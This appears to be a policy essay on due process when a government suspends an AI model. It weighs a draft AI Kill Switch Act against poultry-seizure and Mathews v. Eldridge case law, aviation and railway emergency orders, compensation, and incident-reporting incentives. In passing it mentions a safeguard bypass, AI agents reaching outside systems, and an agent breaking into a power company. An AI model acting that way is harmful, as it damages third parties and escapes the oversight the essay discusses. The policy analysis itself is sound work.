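On 2 October 1906, Chicago health inspectors went to a cold-storage warehouse and demanded 47 barrels of poultry that they considered unfit to eat. A city ordinance required them to seize and destroy such food at once. The warehouse company refused, saying that the poultry was wholesome and would keep for three months, which left plenty of time for a hearing. The inspectors stopped the company's whole business until it handed over the barrels.

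In *North American Cold Storage Company v. City of Chicago* (1908), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that the city didn't have to hold a hearing before seizing and destroying poultry that its inspectors considered unfit to eat. A hearing might drag on while somebody had to guard the poultry. But the inspectors' opinion didn't bind the owner, who could sue afterward, and the inspectors would then have to prove that the poultry had been unfit. The Court also said that stopping the company's whole business seemed "arbitrary and wholly indefensible", although the company's lawyer hadn't asked it to rule on that. Disabling one dangerous AI capability or account is like seizing the barrels of poultry, while withdrawing the model from everyone is closer to closing the warehouse.

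The company's lawyer objected that destroying the poultry would also destroy the evidence. Suspending a model preserves the evidence as long as someone keeps the model, and the U.S. House draft requires the company to preserve the weights and records. But winning damages would be harder now than in 1908, because federal law generally shields officials from personal liability for their work and bars many claims against the government over discretionary decisions. A developer that won in court would probably get its model back but not its lost revenue.

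Courts now decide how much of a hearing someone needs, and when, with a test from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Mathews v. Eldridge* of 1976. George Eldridge lost his disability benefits after a state agency read his questionnaire and his doctors' reports and concluded that he had recovered. He wanted a hearing before the payments stopped. The Court weighed three factors:

1. the private interest that the official action affects;
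2. the risk of a wrong decision under the existing procedure, and how far further safeguards would reduce it;
3. the government's interest, including the cost and effort of those safeguards.

Eldridge lost. He had been able to answer the agency in writing before his payments stopped, and he could have a full hearing later. If he won that hearing, he would receive every missed payment.

In the EU, by contrast, the Charter of Fundamental Rights gives people the right to be heard before an authority acts against them. The AI Act borrows a more detailed rule from EU product safety law, which gives a company at least ten working days to respond. An authority can skip this step if health, safety or a similar public interest makes the measure urgent, but it must then hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review its decision. A developer in Europe therefore wouldn't have to sue just to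 be heard, as the poultry company did. But the authority would be reviewing its own decision, so the developer would still have to go to court for an independent review.

### The three factors applied to a model

If the US government suspends a model used by thousands of operators, the developer's private interest is mostly money. But its losses are harder to repay in full than a missed benefit cheque, because its customers may have moved permanently to a competitor.

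The operators may have an even greater interest, but American law gives them less protection. In *O'Bannon v. Town Court Nursing Center* (1980), the Supreme Court held that residents of a nursing home had no constitutional right to a hearing before the government withdrew the home's certification, even though they might have to move. The government had acted against the home, and the residents suffered only indirectly. A court could treat a hospital that loses its model in the same way, in which case operators would have a right to a hearing only if Congress gave them one.

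The risk of error is probably higher than it was for Eldridge. His case rested on routine medical examinations, whereas experts still disagree about how to measure the danger of an AI model. In June 2026, the government and Anthropic drew opposite conclusions from the same bypass. An extra safeguard could therefore be valuable, especially if it let someone test the disputed claim.

The government's interest is strongest while an attack is under way. The main drawback of a prior hearing is the delay. The administrative cost is low compared with that of Social Security hearings, because the Social Security system has to handle huge numbers of claims, whereas a government might suspend a frontier model only a few times a year.

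The example of the three operators shows how much delay is tolerable. Suppose that a flag has an even chance of being right, that real misuse causes $10 million in damage a day, and that a mistaken week-long suspension costs operators $7.5 million a day, or $52.5 million in total. If a short hearing would catch 40% of mistaken orders, it would save an average of 0.5 × 0.4 × $52.5 million, or $10.5 million. Each day of delay would cost an average of 0.5 × $10 million, or $5 million. A six-hour hearing is therefore clearly worth holding, and the break-even point is about two days. If the misuse causes $100 million in damage a day, it falls to about five hours.

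These figures leave out the chance that a persuasive company talks officials out of a correct order. They also treat the damage as money, which makes little sense for a pathogen. Still, they support a rough division. If an agent is breaking into a power company, officials should act at once. If a researcher has found a weakness that nobody is known to have exploited, officials can give the developer a few hours to reply in writing. They also need to share their evidence, because a reply is much less useful if the developer doesn't know what it has to answer. Anthropic says it received the evidence only verbally in June.

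### The appeal in the AI Kill Switch Act

The bill's deadlines resemble those for emergency orders in aviation, where the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can ground a pilot or an airline immediately. Anyone challenging the emergency has 48 hours to file, and a decision is due in five days. But in aviation, the challenge goes to a separate agency, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), under *Title 49* of the U.S. Code.

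| | AI Kill Switch Act (draft) | FAA emergency order |
|---|---|---|
| Time to contest it | 48 hours after the order | 48 hours after receiving the order |
| Who can contest it | The company under the order | A person affected by its immediate effect |
| Who decides | The department that issued it | The NTSB |
| Time for that decision | Five days, and silence counts as refusal | Five days |
| Can this step pause the order? | The petition doesn't | Yes, if the NTSB finds no emergency |
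| Full review | A federal appeals court, with no deadline for a ruling | The NTSB within 60 days, then a court |

The NTSB can work this fast because it first decides only a narrow question. According to FindLaw, a law judge considers whether the acts alleged in the order amount to an emergency. The judge rules in writing without a hearing but may ask both sides for more information, and the evidence comes later. NTSB's *How to file Emergency Appeals* says that pilots must appeal within ten days and that the hearing will be complete within 30 days unless they waive that limit.

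The reconsideration step in the Kill Switch Act is weaker. The Secretary of Homeland Security would be reconsidering their own recent decision, and would be unlikely to admit a mistake within a week. The Secretary could also refuse the petition without reading it.

One advantage of counting silence as refusal, as the Kill Switch Act does, is that a company would know when the Secretary's time was up. A dispute over coal mining illustrates this. Federal mining law gives the Interior Secretary five days to answer a request for temporary relief from certain stop orders. In *Mullins Coal Co. v. Clark* (1985), the Interior Secretary had received a request on 17 December 1984 and still hadn't acted on 3 January. The trial court found that he had either failed to respond or denied it. But an appeals court ruled that the company should have completed the agency's procedure before suing, according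 to Environmental Law Reporter's *Mullins Coal Co. v. Clark*. The company hadn't followed the rules for requesting a five-day decision, which included giving notice by telephone.

The June order arrived at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday, so under these deadlines Anthropic would have had to petition by Sunday evening. The Secretary could have stayed silent until the following Friday, 19 June. Fable 5 actually returned on 1 July, after negotiations. A successful petition could therefore have saved up to 12 days, but the officials who issued the order would have had to change their minds.

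Even a week is a long time for an operator. The hospital in the earlier example would lose $42 million in the seven days between the order and the deadline for an answer, or $10.5 million if it had a working fallback.

A company losing money every day will file at once, well within the 60-day limit for going to court, but the bill sets no deadline for the ruling. Appeals from NTSB orders to the federal courts often take more than a year, according to Shackelford's *A request to stay an NTSB order must be timely*. Almost any shutdown would be over by then, so the company would need a temporary pause of the shutdown order, which the draft doesn't stop the court from granting. To get one, it would normally have to show that it was likely to win and would otherwise suffer irreparable harm. Showing that it was likely to win could be hard, because judges often defer to the government on national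 security and some of the evidence might be secret.

As drafted, the review would mostly settle whether a past order was lawful. A ruling would restrain the next Secretary, but it wouldn't help the company or hospital in the case. According to Broadband Breakfast, the bill was still with the House Homeland Security Committee in late November 2026, so its sponsors could still copy the aviation procedure. But an AI review board would have to do more in the first five days than an aviation judge does. In June the two sides disagreed about the facts, so the board would have needed staff who could test the bypass themselves.

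### Would developers still report incidents?

A power to intervene could leave officials less well informed by discouraging developers from reporting incidents. Under the draft bill, a developer that reports a covered incident supplies most of the finding the Secretary needs to issue an order. The bill keeps reports out of public records and lets the Secretary consider voluntary disclosure when setting a fine, but neither provision makes a shutdown less likely.

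The same fine for hiding an incident deters a developer with less revenue far more effectively than one with more. Suppose a developer expects a report to bring a 20% chance of an 18-day shutdown, about as long as the one in June. If it earns $500 million a year from the system, the bill's minimum, such a shutdown would cost it about $25 million in revenue, so reporting costs an average of $5 million. Hiding the incident for 100 days past the deadline could bring $200 million in fines, so reporting is cheaper as long as the chance of discovery is above 2.5%. A developer that earns $20 billion a year from its system would lose an average of $197 million by reporting, so hiding the incident would be cheaper unless discovery was almost certain.

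This calculation leaves out lawsuits, damage to reputation and employees who might talk to a journalist. Nobody has measured whether AI companies hide incidents because they fear intervention. After the breach of Hugging Face, several developers volunteered that their agents had reached outside systems, but that was before any law let the Secretary respond with a shutdown.

Aviation faced this problem in the 1970s. In December 1974 a TWA jet hit a mountain in Virginia, killing 92 people. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same mountain after a similar misunderstanding about when to descend. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's. The FAA then set up a national reporting programme, but worried that pilots wouldn't confide in an agency that could punish them. So since 1976 NASA, which has no power over pilots' licences, has collected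 the reports and removed the names. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, unless it involved an accident or a crime.

NASA has received around two million reports, which suggests that people will report mistakes to someone who can't punish them. The number doesn't show how many mistakes go unreported, or how many pilots would have reported theirs even to someone who could punish them.

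Anonymity would work less well in AI than in aviation because AI has so few leading developers. A report that hundreds of agents had attacked a model-sharing platform would point to OpenAI even if it left out the name. Confidential reporting also doesn't help when a danger is still growing, because officials have to know which system to stop. A scheme like aviation's could work for near misses that the developer has already contained. For other incidents, Congress could copy the protection from punishment without the anonymity. A developer that reported promptly would pay no fine for an honest mistake, but officials could still restrict the model.

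Farmers have more to lose from a report than pilots do, because officials may kill the whole herd or flock. Many governments therefore pay for the animals. The British government pays poultry keepers for healthy birds that it culls during an outbreak of avian flu, but not for birds that are already sick or dead. A farmer who waits while the disease spreads is therefore paid for fewer birds. During the bird flu outbreaks of the 2000s, observers in several countries reported that farmers sold or hid sick poultry where compensation was low or slow to arrive. They may also have done so because they distrusted officials.

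Livestock payments can also be too generous, because a farmer who receives more than the animals are worth has little reason to keep the disease out. Paying a developer in full for the suspension of its own faulty model would be a similar mistake.

### Who should be paid

Operators have a better claim to compensation, because most of them did nothing wrong. The 1908 poultry ruling cites an older Massachusetts case, *Miller v. Horton*, in which a health board had ordered a horse killed for supposedly having glanders, a contagious disease. The judges in *Miller* accepted that the law could let officials kill a suspect animal without a prior hearing, but not that it could just leave the owner with the loss. The law could provide a hearing afterwards, for example by offering payment if the animal turned out to be healthy.

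Applied to AI, this would mean paying developers and operators when a reviewer finds that an order was mistaken. Operators could also receive some payment after a correct order if they had reported what they knew. The payment could cover only the losses that would have remained even with a working fallback, which would give operators a reason to keep one. The hospital would then receive at most $1.5 million a day instead of $6 million.

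If compensation for operators came from the agency's own budget, officials might hesitate to act, as bank supervisors did in the 1980s. A levy on large developers, like the premiums banks pay for deposit insurance, would avoid this. TechTarget advises companies to consider intervention in their contracts with AI suppliers before regulation requires it. Such a contract could give operators a refund for each day without service, even without a compensation law.

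### Reasons, expiry dates and conditions for return

The draft Kill Switch Act lacks most of the safeguards that older emergency powers have:

| Safeguard | Example | In the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasons | A railway order must describe the danger | A report to Congress, but no reasons owed to the company |
| Expiry date | A railway order can lapse during a slow review | None |
| Independent technical review | The NTSB reviews FAA orders | None before the court |
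| Compensation | Payment for healthy birds | None |
| Conditions for restoration | A railway order must say how to obtain relief | None |

Written reasons are the easiest safeguard to provide and should come first, because a company can't contest an order or fix a fault that it doesn't understand. The FAA has to tell a pilot its reasons even in an emergency, when it can act without giving the pilot a chance to answer first. Some details may have to stay secret so that attackers can't use them, but the developer could receive them confidentially.

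An expiry date helps most when officials do nothing. Under *49 USC 20104*, the Transportation Secretary can immediately restrict a dangerous railway. If the railway petitions for review and the review takes more than 30 days, the order lapses unless the Secretary decides in writing that the emergency still exists. Under the Kill Switch Act, by contrast, an order would stay in force if officials did nothing. Thirty days would be too long for a model that hospitals use, but Congress could shorten the period to a week and let the Secretary renew the order with fresh reasons. An order could still lapse through an oversight while the danger continued, so a mild restriction, such as keeping the model disconnected from other software, could stay in place for a few more days.

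An expiry date on an order does little to stop an official who wants to punish a company, because that official will renew the order every time. Only an independent reviewer who can suspend the order protects against this, so independent review is the most important addition to the bill. It would also be the hardest to provide, because reviewers would need access to the model and enough skill to test it, and they could not have worked too recently for the developer or its rivals.

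An order that stated conditions for restoration would tell the developer what to repair. *Fables return and fallout* reports that in the letter that partly restored Mythos 5 on 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that weeks of negotiations had brought "significant progress". Engineers cannot test a model against that standard. An order could instead have said that Fable 5 would return once independent testers had tried Amazon's technique a set number of times without getting an answer that would help an attacker. If officials do not yet know enough to write such a condition on the first day, they could issue the order without it and add it within 72 hours, after hearing from the developer.
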